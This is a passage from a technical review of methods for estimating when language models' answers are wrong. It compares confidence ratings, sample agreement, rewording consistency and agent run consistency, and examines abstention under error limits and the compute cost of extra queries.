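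To reduce computation, the researchers also trained a small network to predict the average dissimilarity from the model's internal activations, so that new answers need no further samples. On question answering, the product that uses this prediction scored 0.449 for Llama, 0.503 for Mistral and 0.492 for Falcon. For Llama and Mistral, it keeps most of the gain from real samples, which suggests that the activations from a single pass already contain much of the information that repeated sampling provides.

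### Stated confidence with repeated samples

Many commercial systems do not reveal token probabilities, which leaves verbalized confidence and sample agreement to measure uncertainty. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tests both on three open reasoning models, which answered questions from 17 tasks and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers generated ten responses per question and repeatedly drew two, five or eight of them. Verbalized confidence is the mean rating among the drawn responses that give the majority answer, and the combined score is the unweighted average of this rating and sample agreement. As in CoCoA, all responses to a question come from the same prompt.

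The table gives the mean AUROC in each subject area.

| Subject area | Signal | Two samples | Five samples | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Verbalized confidence | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Sample agreement | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and related subjects | Verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Sample agreement | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
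| | Combined | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | Verbalized confidence | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Sample agreement | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, and on 14 of the 17 individual tasks, combining the two signals from two samples beat using either signal alone from eight. The exceptions were AIME, where agreement among eight samples scored 0.900 and the two-sample combination scored 0.895; law, where agreement scored 0.668 and the combination 0.654; and GPQA, where stated confidence scored 0.808 and the combination 0.803. On GSM8K the combination was ahead by only 0.002. The two-sample and eight-sample scores do not cover exactly the same answers, because the majority answer can change as samples are added. In mathematics, the majority answer was right 89.6% of the time with two samples and 91.9% with eight.

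Part of the result comes from using only two samples, which limits agreement to 0.5 or 1. Most questions therefore tie, and agreement alone cannot rank them. In the combined score, a pair of responses that disagree can outrank a pair that agree only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher. In practice, the combination mostly puts the agreeing pairs first and uses stated confidence to sort within each group. This helps explain why varying the weights widely had little effect on AUROC.

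Because of those ties, the gain over stated confidence is more informative than the gain over agreement. With two samples, adding agreement to stated confidence raised AUROC by 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in science and 0.045 in the humanities. With eight samples, the gains were 0.070, 0.037 and 0.044. Agreement therefore adds to stated confidence even when both use the same number of samples.

The researchers conclude that the signals complement each other best in mathematics and suggest that this may reflect the models' training. But AIME supplied only 60 problems, and gpt-oss-20b got nearly all of them right, so its AUROC there depends on a handful of errors. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics from adding agreement falls to 0.051 with two samples and 0.044 with eight, similar to the gains elsewhere. The wording of the request for confidence also contributed to the gain. In a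 separate comparison, a plainer request raised the AUROC of stated confidence in mathematics from 0.694 to 0.732, which would have left less room for improvement.

The study includes no token probabilities. Gabriel and Wang's small gain on short factual questions suggests that sample agreement may add less to a good token-based score than to a confidence rating that the model writes out.

### A classifier with a rewording among its features

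*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) includes a related question in its combination of signals. The method calls Mistral 7B about 30 times per question to collect one greedy answer, 25 further samples, one answer with step-by-step reasoning, one rewording of the question and one answer to that rewording. It then computes 31 features from this output for a classifier built from decision trees.

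Most of the features measure properties of the repeated samples, such as how many different meanings they express and how far apart they are. Others use token probabilities, and one compares the direct answer with the step-by-step answer. Only *paraphrase stability*, which measures how similar the answers to the original and reworded questions are, clearly uses an answer to a different question. Two features have "subquestion" in their names, but the list of model calls includes no subquestions, and Bera and colleagues describe these features as proxies.

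The headline comparison is an AUROC of 0.8249 for the best run against 0.5951 for semantic entropy alone. The best run used a different classifier from the main one, which averaged 0.8123 over five random splits. The baseline is also weak, because the researchers used semantic entropy without training a classifier on it and did not reverse features that ranked answers in the wrong direction. Cluster entropy, another feature, scored 0.2806 alone and would score 0.719 if reversed. The main classifier would then lead the best single feature by about 0.09 instead of 0.22.

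Pooling seven datasets with very different error rates creates a larger problem. The next table also gives the method's AUROC when Bera and colleagues trained and tested it within each dataset.

| Dataset | Questions | Error rate | AUROC within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 40.5% | 0.751 |
| PopQA | 800 | 72.0% | 0.713 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 29.7% | 0.649 |
| MuSiQue | 800 | 85.0% | 0.647 |
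| Natural Questions | 800 | 81.0% | 0.577 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,000 | 84.5% | 0.563 |
| BoolQ | 800 | 27.0% | 0.541 |

Every value in the last column is below the pooled result, and their mean is 0.634. The smaller training sets may account for some of the drop. But a rule that scored each question only by its dataset's error rate would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.78. The earlier example of high- and low-confidence answers shows the same effect.

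Bera and colleagues rescale each feature within each dataset, which removes differences in the averages but may not hide where a question came from. A feature that can take only six values, for instance, will take a different six values in each dataset after rescaling, and decision trees could learn to recognize them. The classifier may therefore owe much of its pooled score to identifying datasets. (The sizes in the table add up to 6,017 questions, although the stated total is 7,617.)

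The correctness labels add further uncertainty. An answer counted as correct if its numerical representation had a similarity of at least 0.85 to that of a reference answer. A correct answer written as a full sentence could fail this test if the reference was one word, so some features may predict an answer's form rather than its correctness.

Measuring what consistency contributed would require removing it and changing nothing else. The closest test in *BEACON* removes groups of features to reduce the number of model calls.

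| Features kept | Number of features | Model calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 30 | 0.7885 |
| Without features comparing token distributions across samples | 27 | 22 | 0.7845 |
| Also without step-by-step features | 24 | 15 | 0.7792 |
| Core features based on meaning | 10 | 10 | 0.7655 |
| Smallest set | 4 | 5 | 0.7795 |

No row removes only paraphrase stability, and none removes all the consistency features while keeping token probabilities. The smallest feature set measures how the samples differ in meaning, so it apparently doesn't use the rewording. Adding the other 27 features, including paraphrase stability, raises AUROC by only 0.009, which is well within the uncertainty of a single split (the full classifier's 95% interval was 0.763 to 0.825).

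Paraphrase stability ranked eleventh in feature importance, with 2.6% of the total. This figure measures how much the trees used the feature. It doesn't measure how far AUROC would fall without it, because overlapping features can substitute for one another. A single rewording is also a weak test of consistency across related questions. Bera and colleagues suggest using three to five rewordings and adding negations, but have not yet tested either.

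## Coverage and accuracy when the system may abstain

A combined score with a higher AUROC may not help a system that has to keep its errors below a fixed limit. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong. Each of two scores sorts these answers into two groups, as a check of whether all samples agree would.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper group | 70 right, 5 wrong | 40 right, 0 wrong |
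| Lower group | 10 right, 15 wrong | 40 right, 20 wrong |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Coverage at a 5% error limit | 0% | 40% |
| Coverage at a 10% error limit | 75% | 40% |

Score A has the higher AUROC because 15 of the 20 errors fall in its lower group. But the other five make up 6.7% of its upper group, so a system with a 5% error limit cannot use score A. With score B, the same system can answer 40 questions without an error. At a 10% limit, score A is better. The two measures can favor different scores because AUROC weights every pair of right and wrong answers equally, while performance under a strict limit depends on the few errors ranked near the top.

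AURC gives those errors more weight, and it often improves when AUROC does. For example, the self-check that gave Qwen2.5 7B a much higher AUROC than averaged log-probability on Phalod's science questions also lowered its AURC, from 0.364 to 0.143. But AURC averages over many limits that a user would never choose. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, trained two small models to score answers to questions about images. One predicts only whether the answer is right, and the other also judges whether the answering model zoomed in on the relevant part of the image and whether its answer fits what is there. On 800 answers from Gemini 3 Pro, the simpler model had the better AURC (0.035 against 0.044). At a 1% error limit, however, it covered only 4.5% of the answers, against 14.4% for the other model. At a 5% limit, the simpler model covered more, 56.5% against 50.9%. Because 14.4% is only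 115 answers, and a 1% limit allows one error among them, results at such strict limits depend on where a few errors rank.

Some scores cannot meet a strict limit on the error rate at any useful coverage. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, call this a "risk floor". Although semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers shared a score near zero, so no threshold could separate them. On biomedical questions, none of the entropy-based scores for Ministral 8B could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system withheld nearly every answer.

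*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical questions. For Qwen3-8B, the risk–coverage curve for final agreement is flat, so withholding the answers with less agreement hardly lowers the error rate. Token probability does worse at low coverage, where the answers it ranks highest are wrong more often than the rest. A consistency check could lower a risk floor only by finding errors among the answers that confidence ranks highest.

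### Rewordings as a filter

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested whether rewordings can help a model decide which questions about pictures to answer. The method has three steps:

1. The main model answers the question.
2. A small model receives the picture and the answer, but not the question, and writes up to five questions that should have the same answer.
3. The main model answers the new questions, and the consistency score is the number of times its answer stays the same.

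Because the small model never sees the original question, many of its questions are not rewordings of it. For example, the original question "What type of food are the people eating?", with the answer "big sandwich", led to "why are the people hungry?" A different answer to that second question does not indicate an error. The method can also miss a real error. Suppose the main model is asked what is behind a surfer and wrongly answers "surfboard". The small model might then ask what the surfer is standing on, and the main model would answer "surfboard" again, this time correctly. The check therefore partly measures whether the answer fits the picture rather than whether it answers the original question.

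The main results come from BLIP and ALBEF, two models with about 200 million parameters each. Khan and Fu sorted the questions into overlapping slices, each containing the questions whose answers stayed the same under at least a given number of rewordings. Within each slice, they ranked answers by the main model's confidence and found the largest coverage possible at each error limit. The table shows BLIP's results on OK-VQA, a set of 5,000 picture questions that require outside knowledge. The columns headed "of all" are estimates.

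| Error limit | Confidence alone | Five agree: of slice | Five agree: of all | At least one agrees: of slice | At least one agrees: of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

At a 20% limit, confidence alone covers 0.25 of all questions. When all five rewordings agree, coverage is 0.44 of the questions in that slice. The table's 0.95 coverage at the 40% limit must also be a share of the slice, because Khan and Fu put only about 40% of OK-VQA questions there. The 0.44 is therefore about 0.18 of all questions, less than confidence achieves alone, and the same is true at every limit in the table. An operator who answered only when all five rewordings agreed would lose coverage, because the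 rule also discards many confident right answers.

Higher coverage within a more consistent slice does not prove that consistency adds information beyond confidence. Khan and Fu found that more consistent slices contain a larger share of high-confidence answers, so the consistency check may partly reflect confidence.

The last column shows more encouraging results for a rule that discards only the questions on which no rewording gave the original answer. According to Khan and Fu, the 60% of questions outside the top slice are spread roughly evenly over the other five levels of consistency, or about 12% at each. Assuming an even spread, at least one rewording would agree on 88% of all questions, and the rule would slightly improve on confidence alone at most limits. Coverage would rise from 0.25 to 0.26 at the 20% limit and from 0.61 to 0.65 at the 40% limit. The first gain would disappear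 if the share of questions with no agreement were 17% instead of 12%. Still, the results suggest that consistency may be more useful for rejecting a few very inconsistent answers than for selecting the most consistent ones.

The filter did worst on AdVQA, a set of 10,000 questions that people wrote to fool such models. At a 30% error limit, BLIP's coverage fell from 0.09 for all questions to 0.04 in the top slice. The questions were spread almost evenly over the six levels of consistency, so the top slice holds about 1,700 of them. BLIP would answer about 70 of those, compared with about 900 questions using confidence alone. ALBEF's coverage rose from 0.07 to 0.12, but the 0.12 is a share of the top slice, which would have to contain more than 58% of all questions for the filter to answer more than confidence alone allows.

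In Kalita and Singh's tests of image classifiers, consistency added most where confidence was inflated. BLIP's confidence was also inflated on AdVQA, exceeding accuracy by 0.21 to 0.38 even after rescaling, yet consistency had its weakest relation to accuracy there. The difference may arise because, when a difficult question tricks BLIP into naming the wrong object in a picture, the small model writes new questions about that object without the trick, and BLIP can answer them consistently.

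On VQAv2, which resembles the training data of both BLIP and ALBEF, coverage at a 1% error limit was 0.55 overall and 0.70 in the top slice. Khan and Fu report these results in a separate table for each model, but the two tables appear identical in every cell. Different models are very unlikely to match in every cell, so one table is probably a copy of the other, and the results should count as evidence about one model at most.

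### Joint thresholds

A fairer test would let the confidence required for an answer depend on its consistency. The table below shows how this could help, using 1,000 hypothetical answers and a 20% error limit.

| Confidence | Rewordings agree | Rewordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| High | 200 answers, 20 wrong | 200 answers, 60 wrong |
| Medium | 150 answers, 30 wrong | 150 answers, 90 wrong |
| Low | 50 answers, 40 wrong | 250 answers, 225 wrong |

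With confidence alone, the system can give the 400 high-confidence answers, of which 80 (20%) are wrong. If it instead requires the rewordings to agree, it can give the 350 high- and medium-confidence answers in the left-hand column. Adding the other 50 answers in that column would raise the error rate to 22.5%. The 350 answers are 88% of the column but only 35% of all answers. A joint rule gives every high-confidence answer, plus the medium-confidence answers whose rewordings agree. It covers 550 answers, of which 110 are wrong, so coverage rises from 40% with confidence alone to 55% at the same 20% error rate.

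In general, a joint rule gives an answer if

confidence ≥ t(n)

where n is the number of rewordings that agree and t(n) is the threshold for that number. The threshold should fall as n rises, if consistency is informative. Confidence alone is the special case in which t(n) is the same for every n. A nested regression leads to the same kind of rule if the system applies a single threshold to the predicted probability of being right, and both need a separate set of test answers.

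The most useful evidence would be risk–coverage curves for confidence, related-question consistency and a joint rule, all plotted for the same answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have plotted all three. Phillips and colleagues come closest, but their second signal is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. They combined the probe with each entropy-based score in a logistic regression and tested the combination on four small models and three question sets.

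The combination generally improved both AUROC and the risk–coverage curve. On the biomedical questions with Ministral 8B, it lowered the risk floor, and thresholds set for a strict risk limit came closer to meeting it on new questions. The probe helped because it gave different scores to answers that all had zero semantic entropy, often scoring wrong answers as riskier than right ones. The clearest exception was on a harder medical set, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help thresholds meet their limits. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a mild bias in favor of the combination, because they fitted the probe and the regression to the same answers.

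These results show that a second signal can extend coverage at strict limits if it separates answers that the first signal scores equally. But the probe is trained on labeled answers and does not use further questions, so its success does not show that related questions would work as well.

### Related questions for low-confidence answers

Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, present ReCoVERR, a method that uses related questions in one part of a joint rule. If the model's confidence in an answer about an image meets the usual threshold, the system gives the answer without further checks. Otherwise, it looks for evidence that would justify answering anyway:

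1. Other vision models list the objects in the image and describe parts of it.
2. GPT-3.5 writes ten related questions, and the main model answers them.
3. The system keeps an answer as evidence only if the main model's confidence in it is at least 1 minus the error limit, so 0.80 for a 20% limit.
4. A language model judges whether each piece of evidence matters, by comparing how well the evidence and its negation support the original answer.
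5. If the combined evidence supports the original answer with a probability of at least 0.9, the system gives it. Otherwise, it asks more questions, and it abstains after ten rounds.

In one example, a model answers with low confidence that a floor has tiles of two colors. When asked which colors, it answers "red and white" with high confidence, which supports the original answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on 1,075 A-OKVQA questions, which require common sense or outside knowledge. They also tested a version that stops after step 1 and uses only the descriptions from the other vision models. Each cell in the table gives coverage, with the actual error rate in parentheses.

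| Model | Error limit | Confidence alone | Plus descriptions | Plus related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10% | 3.8% (6.1%) | 23.5% (13.8%) | 26.0% (14.3%) |
| BLIP-2 | 20% | 24.1% (14.9%) | 35.1% (17.0%) | 47.3% (21.7%) |
| InstructBLIP, calibrated | 10% | 26.4% (8.5%) | 34.1% (10.4%) | 38.7% (11.8%) |
| InstructBLIP, calibrated | 20% | 56.6% (17.5%) | 59.7% (17.8%) | 65.0% (18.6%) |
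| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% (8.2%) | 30.0% (9.6%) | 45.4% (11.3%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% (16.5%) | 61.8% (17.3%) | 72.7% (19.5%) |

The full method raises coverage in every row, by 8 to 23 percentage points. But it also raises the error rate, which exceeds the limit in all three rows with a 10% limit and in one of the three with a 20% limit. Of the additional answers, 15% to 19% were wrong at the 10% limit and 26% to 33% at the 20% limit. The method stays within the limit in the other two rows only because the error rate using confidence alone was below 20%, which left room for more errors.

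The confidence-only method could also have used that room with a lower threshold. In the BLIP-2 rows, the full method with a 10% limit answered 26.0% of the questions with an error rate of 14.3%. Confidence alone, with its threshold set for a 20% limit, answered 24.1% with an error rate of 14.9%. At similar error rates, the gain in coverage is about 2 percentage points instead of 22.

For LLaVA, a straight line between the two confidence-only results gives about 38% coverage at an error rate of 11.3%, compared with 45.4% for the full method. Extending the line to an error rate of 19.5% gives about 72%, almost the same as the full method's 72.7%. These rough estimates suggest that the benefit at equal error rates is much smaller than the headline gains and varies by model.

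The descriptions also account for part of the gain, especially at the 10% limit, where they provided almost all of it for BLIP-2. They add information from other models and require no related questions. The related questions contributed most for LLaVA at the 10% limit, raising coverage from 30.0% to 45.4%.

The confidence filter in step 3 was essential. When Srinivasan and colleagues accepted evidence with a confidence of only 0.5, under a 20% error limit, the error rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% for a calibrated version of BLIP-2 and from 18.6% to 25.9% for InstructBLIP. Agreement between two low-confidence answers is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Removing the relevance test in step 4 had little effect on either model's error rate.

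Thresholds also transferred poorly to other questions. When Srinivasan and colleagues applied thresholds from A-OKVQA to OK-VQA with a 20% error limit, calibrated BLIP-2 had an error rate of 25.7% with the full ReCoVERR method and 15.4% with confidence alone. The corresponding rates for InstructBLIP were 22.8% and 18.5%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that the scores used by both ReCoVERR and Khan and Fu's method are too coarse, and that neither method achieves much coverage at strict error limits.

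ReCoVERR asks related questions only when confidence is low, so it cannot catch confident errors. It therefore tests whether consistency can recover correct answers that a confidence threshold would withhold. A rule that fully combined confidence and consistency would also check confident answers and withhold those with strong evidence against them.

### Repeated runs of an agent

Abstention is also useful for agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 HotpotQA questions by searching for documents and reading them. Each model attempted every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Repeating the same task measures sample agreement, not related-question consistency, but the runs can be compared by their actions as well as their final answers.

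Measures of consistency across runs predicted wrong majority answers with AUROCs of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These values may be slightly optimistic because Mehta reports the best measure for each model. The abstention test used a simpler rule, under which the system answered only when every run in a group of three or five agreed.

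| Model | Accuracy of one run | Three agree: accuracy | Three agree: coverage | Five agree: accuracy | Five agree: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 88.4% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 90.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 88.7% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 58.4% |

For three of the models, requiring three runs to agree raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. Answering every question with the majority answer of three runs raised it by at most 2 points, so most of the benefit came from abstaining. Requiring five runs to agree added little. Under that rule, only GPT-5 had an error rate below 10% (9.8%), and it had to withhold more than half of its answers.

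Gemini had the highest AUROC but gained almost nothing from abstaining. Its AUROC is based on the number of different action sequences across ten runs, while the abstention rule compares final answers. On the 122 of 200 questions where Gemini used at most two sequences, its accuracy was 86.5%. Abstaining on the rest would have given much higher accuracy than the rule based on three answers, at similar coverage (61% against 64.7%), though the comparison is approximate because it uses ten runs for one method and three for the other. Gemini apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, which a comparison of answers cannot detect.

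Errors that a model makes in the same way every time limit all of these rules. Between 5.5% and 10% of the tasks had a wrong majority answer and at most two action sequences. Such tasks made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another test on HotpotQA. Of 94 questions, 62 had an accuracy of at least 80% across runs, and 21 had a consistent majority answer but an accuracy of 20% or less. If a filter kept both groups, about a quarter of the answers would still be wrong.

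Easy questions tend to produce both right answers and consistent behavior, so Mehta also controlled for difficulty, measured as average accuracy across all four models. Without this control, accuracy on tasks with at most two action sequences was 18 to 45 percentage points higher than on tasks with four or more. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 points for three models and disappeared for Claude.

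With difficulty held fixed, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy across all the questions was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. So for every model except Gemini, much of the apparent benefit of consistency came from separating easy questions from hard ones. But the control may be too strict, because the average accuracy used to measure difficulty includes the accuracy of the model being tested, which is part of the outcome.

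On the 36 hardest questions, consistency was a poor guide to correctness. Models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With a more tolerant scoring rule, consistent behavior was again associated with higher accuracy, by 9 to 16 percentage points.

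Controlling for difficulty does not control for confidence, but Mehta also compared consistency with stated confidence on 100 questions. Consistency across five runs had AUROCs of 0.651 for Claude, 0.734 for GPT-5 and 0.739 for Llama, while stated confidence had 0.522, 0.547 and 0.481. A regression on both signals had 0.646, 0.727 and 0.701, which is much better than stated confidence alone but no better than consistency alone. Stated confidence was a weak baseline that ranked answers about as well as guessing, and the comparison did not include token probability.

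Stated confidence did better in *GraphACM* (2026), which tested newer models on household, app and shopping tasks. It had an average AUROC of 0.769 for predicting whether an agent would succeed, while a measure of how consistently the agent acted across runs scored 0.811. This gap was much smaller than in Mehta's comparison. Consistency was least useful on the shopping tasks, where unsuccessful runs could also follow similar steps.

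## The cost of extra queries

A rule that answers only when five runs agree needs all five runs, even on questions where it then abstains. Asking related questions takes further compute, because a model usually has to write them and compare the replies. Whether a check is worth using depends on this extra compute as well as on the errors it catches.

### Model calls per answer

The table counts the calls each method makes in addition to the one that produces the answer.

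| Method | Questions to the model | Writing, filtering and comparing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbalized confidence, stated with the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(True) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten repeated samples in *SAC3* | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ten rewordings in *SAC3* | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Rewordings plus a second model in *SAC3* | 21 | 32 | 53 |
| Existence questions, Agrawal | 30 | 0 | 30 |
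| Author question, Agrawal | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Neighbor-Consistency Belief, Xu and colleagues | 108 | not counted | over 108 |

Ten rewordings take 31 calls: one to write them all, ten to check their meaning, ten to answer them and ten to compare the results with the original. The researchers' estimate counts only the calls that answer questions, so ten rewordings appear to take as many calls as ten samples. They suggest using two to four rewordings and merging the comparisons into one call. With four rewordings and the meaning checks merged as well, the total would fall to seven calls, but they did not test how merging affects accuracy. Repeated sampling can also take fewer calls than the table shows, since a program can compare numbers or multiple-choice letters without a model.

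Of the related-question checks in the table, the author question takes the fewest calls. It needs six, three to generate author lists and three to compare them in pairs. A single existence template takes ten calls and did about equally well for GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues drew 30 samples for each target question and ten for each of its neighbors, which averaged 7.84 per question. Their 2,000 facts therefore required about 217,000 samples per model, not counting the work of writing and verifying the neighbors. Asking each neighbor only once would reduce the number of samples per fact from about 108 to 38. But a single wrong reply would then set the score to zero, because the score multiplies the neighbors' frequencies together.

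### Tokens, money and waiting time

One more sample from a reasoning model can use as many tokens as a thousand short calls. Agrawal used about 2.2 million tokens to run every check on GPT-4's 1,000 titles, or roughly 60 tokens per call. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, a single sample could reach 60,000 tokens.

That study also compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b at matched token budgets, with either a few long samples or many short ones. Sample agreement was much less informative with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained informative. Having the model reread its reasoning and rate the answer in a separate pass gave little or no improvement over a rating given with the answer. In mathematics, the best version of this method had an AUROC of 0.738, against 0.732 for the rating given with the answer. In science, the extra pass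 did slightly worse (0.764 against 0.772).

At May 2023 prices, Agrawal's checks cost about 7.4 cents per title with GPT-4 and half a cent with ChatGPT. The Bing search that supplied the correct labels cost 2.5 cents per title. The paper calls its methods "impractically expensive" and acknowledges that a publication index would detect invented references more accurately. Asking a model related questions makes more sense for claims that can't simply be looked up.

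Waiting time depends on how many calls must run one after another. Repeated samples can all run at the same time as the original answer. Rewordings need three rounds: one to write them, one to filter and answer them, and one to compare the results. They depend only on the question, so the first two rounds can start before the original answer is ready. A question about the answer, such as who wrote a cited book, has to wait for that answer. ReCoVERR is slower still, because it may go through ten rounds of questions before it abstains.

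Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that CoCoA, which relies on repeated samples, may require too much computation where latency is critical.

### Equal budgets in practice

None of the related-question studies in the earlier sections gives both sides exactly the same budget, and the mismatches run in both directions.

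*SAC3* compares rewording with repeated sampling using ten answers for each, but rewording takes 31 calls and repeated sampling takes 20. With 31 calls, the repeated-sampling baseline could have drawn 15 samples and compared each with the original answer. The gap in tokens is probably smaller than the gap in calls, since most of the additional calls ask for a yes or no.

In other comparisons, the confidence signals used more calls. Gupta and colleagues compared two rewordings with 20 samples, Joo and colleagues compared one additional reply with eight, and Agrawal compared six calls for the author question with at least ten for the existence questions. When related questions match or beat a confidence signal that used more calls, extra computation cannot explain the result.

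*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* has the cleanest equal-budget comparison because it computes stated confidence, agreement and their average from the same samples, though all three are confidence signals. Ding's comparison on 50 science questions was less even because it used ten stated ratings per question but only one reading of P(True). P(True) was also measured on the model's most common answer, which the system can identify only by sampling first.

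### Stopping early and switching models

An operator can offset the extra calls for related questions by drawing fewer repeated samples. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus, using the 50 samples already drawn for each question. The rule needed 19.8 samples on average, and the majority answer's error rate was 60.3%, the same as with all 50. If the calls are of similar length, the roughly 30 samples saved on an average question could be replaced by five sets of six related questions. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the rule saved 82% of the samples.

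The simulation shows that later samples rarely improve the majority answer, but not that agreement among fewer samples separates right answers from wrong ones as well as agreement among all of them. The rule also stops sampling soonest when the model keeps giving the same answer, so many of the samples it saves are on questions where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

Ding also tested using agreement to decide when to use a more expensive model. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers first, and if its samples disagree, the question goes to the more expensive model.

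| Policy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Cascade based on agreement | 30% to 36% |
| Random routing | 30% to 34% |
| Perfect routing | 44% |

With both at their best settings, the cascade beat random routing by at most two percentage points, and it did worse than always using the mid-sized model. Agreement helped identify hard questions, but sending them to the largest model helped little because that model was no more accurate than the mid-sized one. Even perfect routing would have gained only four points over GPT-4.1 mini. Ding labels these figures as GPQA results, but they are 10 to 15 points below the GPQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper and close to the averages over GPQA and AIME. A labeling error would not change the ranking of the policies.

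### Checking only some of the answers

A system can also save calls by checking only some answers. With six extra calls per answer, checking 10,000 answers takes 60,000 calls, while checking only the 30% with the lowest confidence takes 18,000.

To see what the policy that uses fewer queries misses, suppose that 1,080 of the 3,000 low-confidence answers are wrong (36%), and 420 of the other 7,000 (6%). Suppose also that the check flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 confident answers.

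| Answers checked | Calls | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 60,000 | 600 | 850 |
| The 3,000 with lowest confidence | 18,000 | 432 | 192 |
| A random 3,000 of the other 7,000 | 18,000 | 72 | 282 |
| The 3,000 with lowest confidence and a random 700 of the others | 22,200 | 449 | 258 |

Checking only the low-confidence answers catches 72% of the errors that a full check would catch, using 30% of the calls. That figure overstates the benefit, because these answers could already be identified as doubtful from their low confidence. An operator who would withhold them anyway gains no protection from the check and can use it only to decide which ones to release. Of the 2,376 low-confidence answers that the check did not flag, 27% were wrong.

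The policy leaves all 420 confident errors unchecked, although a second signal could add the most there. It also produces no evidence about whether the check works on confident answers.

Checking a random tenth of the 7,000 confident answers takes another 4,200 calls and catches only about 17 errors, but it helps show whether checking the rest is worthwhile. The check would flag about 83 of the 700 answers. A person who reviewed those 83 could estimate that the check catches 24 errors per 1,000 confident answers, with a standard error of about 6. If the model instead repeated most of its confident errors in the related questions, the check might flag only 10% of those errors, the same rate as for right answers. It would then catch about 4 errors in the sample instead of 17, and extending it to all 7,000 answers would waste calls. The sample should be random because taking the least confident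 answers would again leave out the most confident errors.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its price if the errors it catches would have cost more than the calls. The break-even point is

cost of an uncaught error = (1,000 × calls per check × price per call) / errors caught per 1,000 checks

At six calls per check and an illustrative 0.2 cents per call, 1,000 checks cost $12. In the example, 1,000 checks catch 144 errors if run on low-confidence answers and 24 if run on confident ones. The check breaks even if an uncaught error costs about 8 cents in the low-confidence group or 50 cents in the confident group.

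Flags also cost money if someone has to review them. Adding that cost gives

cost of an uncaught error = (cost of 1,000 checks + flags × cost per review) / errors caught per 1,000 checks

Every 1,000 checks produce 208 flags among low-confidence answers and 118 among confident ones. If each review costs $1, the break-even values rise to $1.53 and $5.42, respectively. Reviews then make up over 90% of the total cost in the confident group, so reducing false alarms would save more than reducing calls.

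The count of errors caught should include only those that would otherwise have reached a user, which excludes errors in answers the operator already withholds. If the alternative is to use the same number of calls for repeated samples, the count should include only the additional errors that related questions catch beyond those caught by repeated sampling, with the same number of answers flagged.

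### Single-pass substitutes

Another way to reduce computation is to draw the extra samples only while training a probe, which learns to predict semantic entropy from a single pass. The probe can then avoid the computational overhead of semantic entropy, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts at five to ten times.

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such probes with real sampling on seven open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a small "student" network to predict, before a model had written any answer, how the meanings of its answers would be distributed. The table gives the mean AUROC for predicting errors on 1,000 test questions from each set.

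| Method | Samples per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
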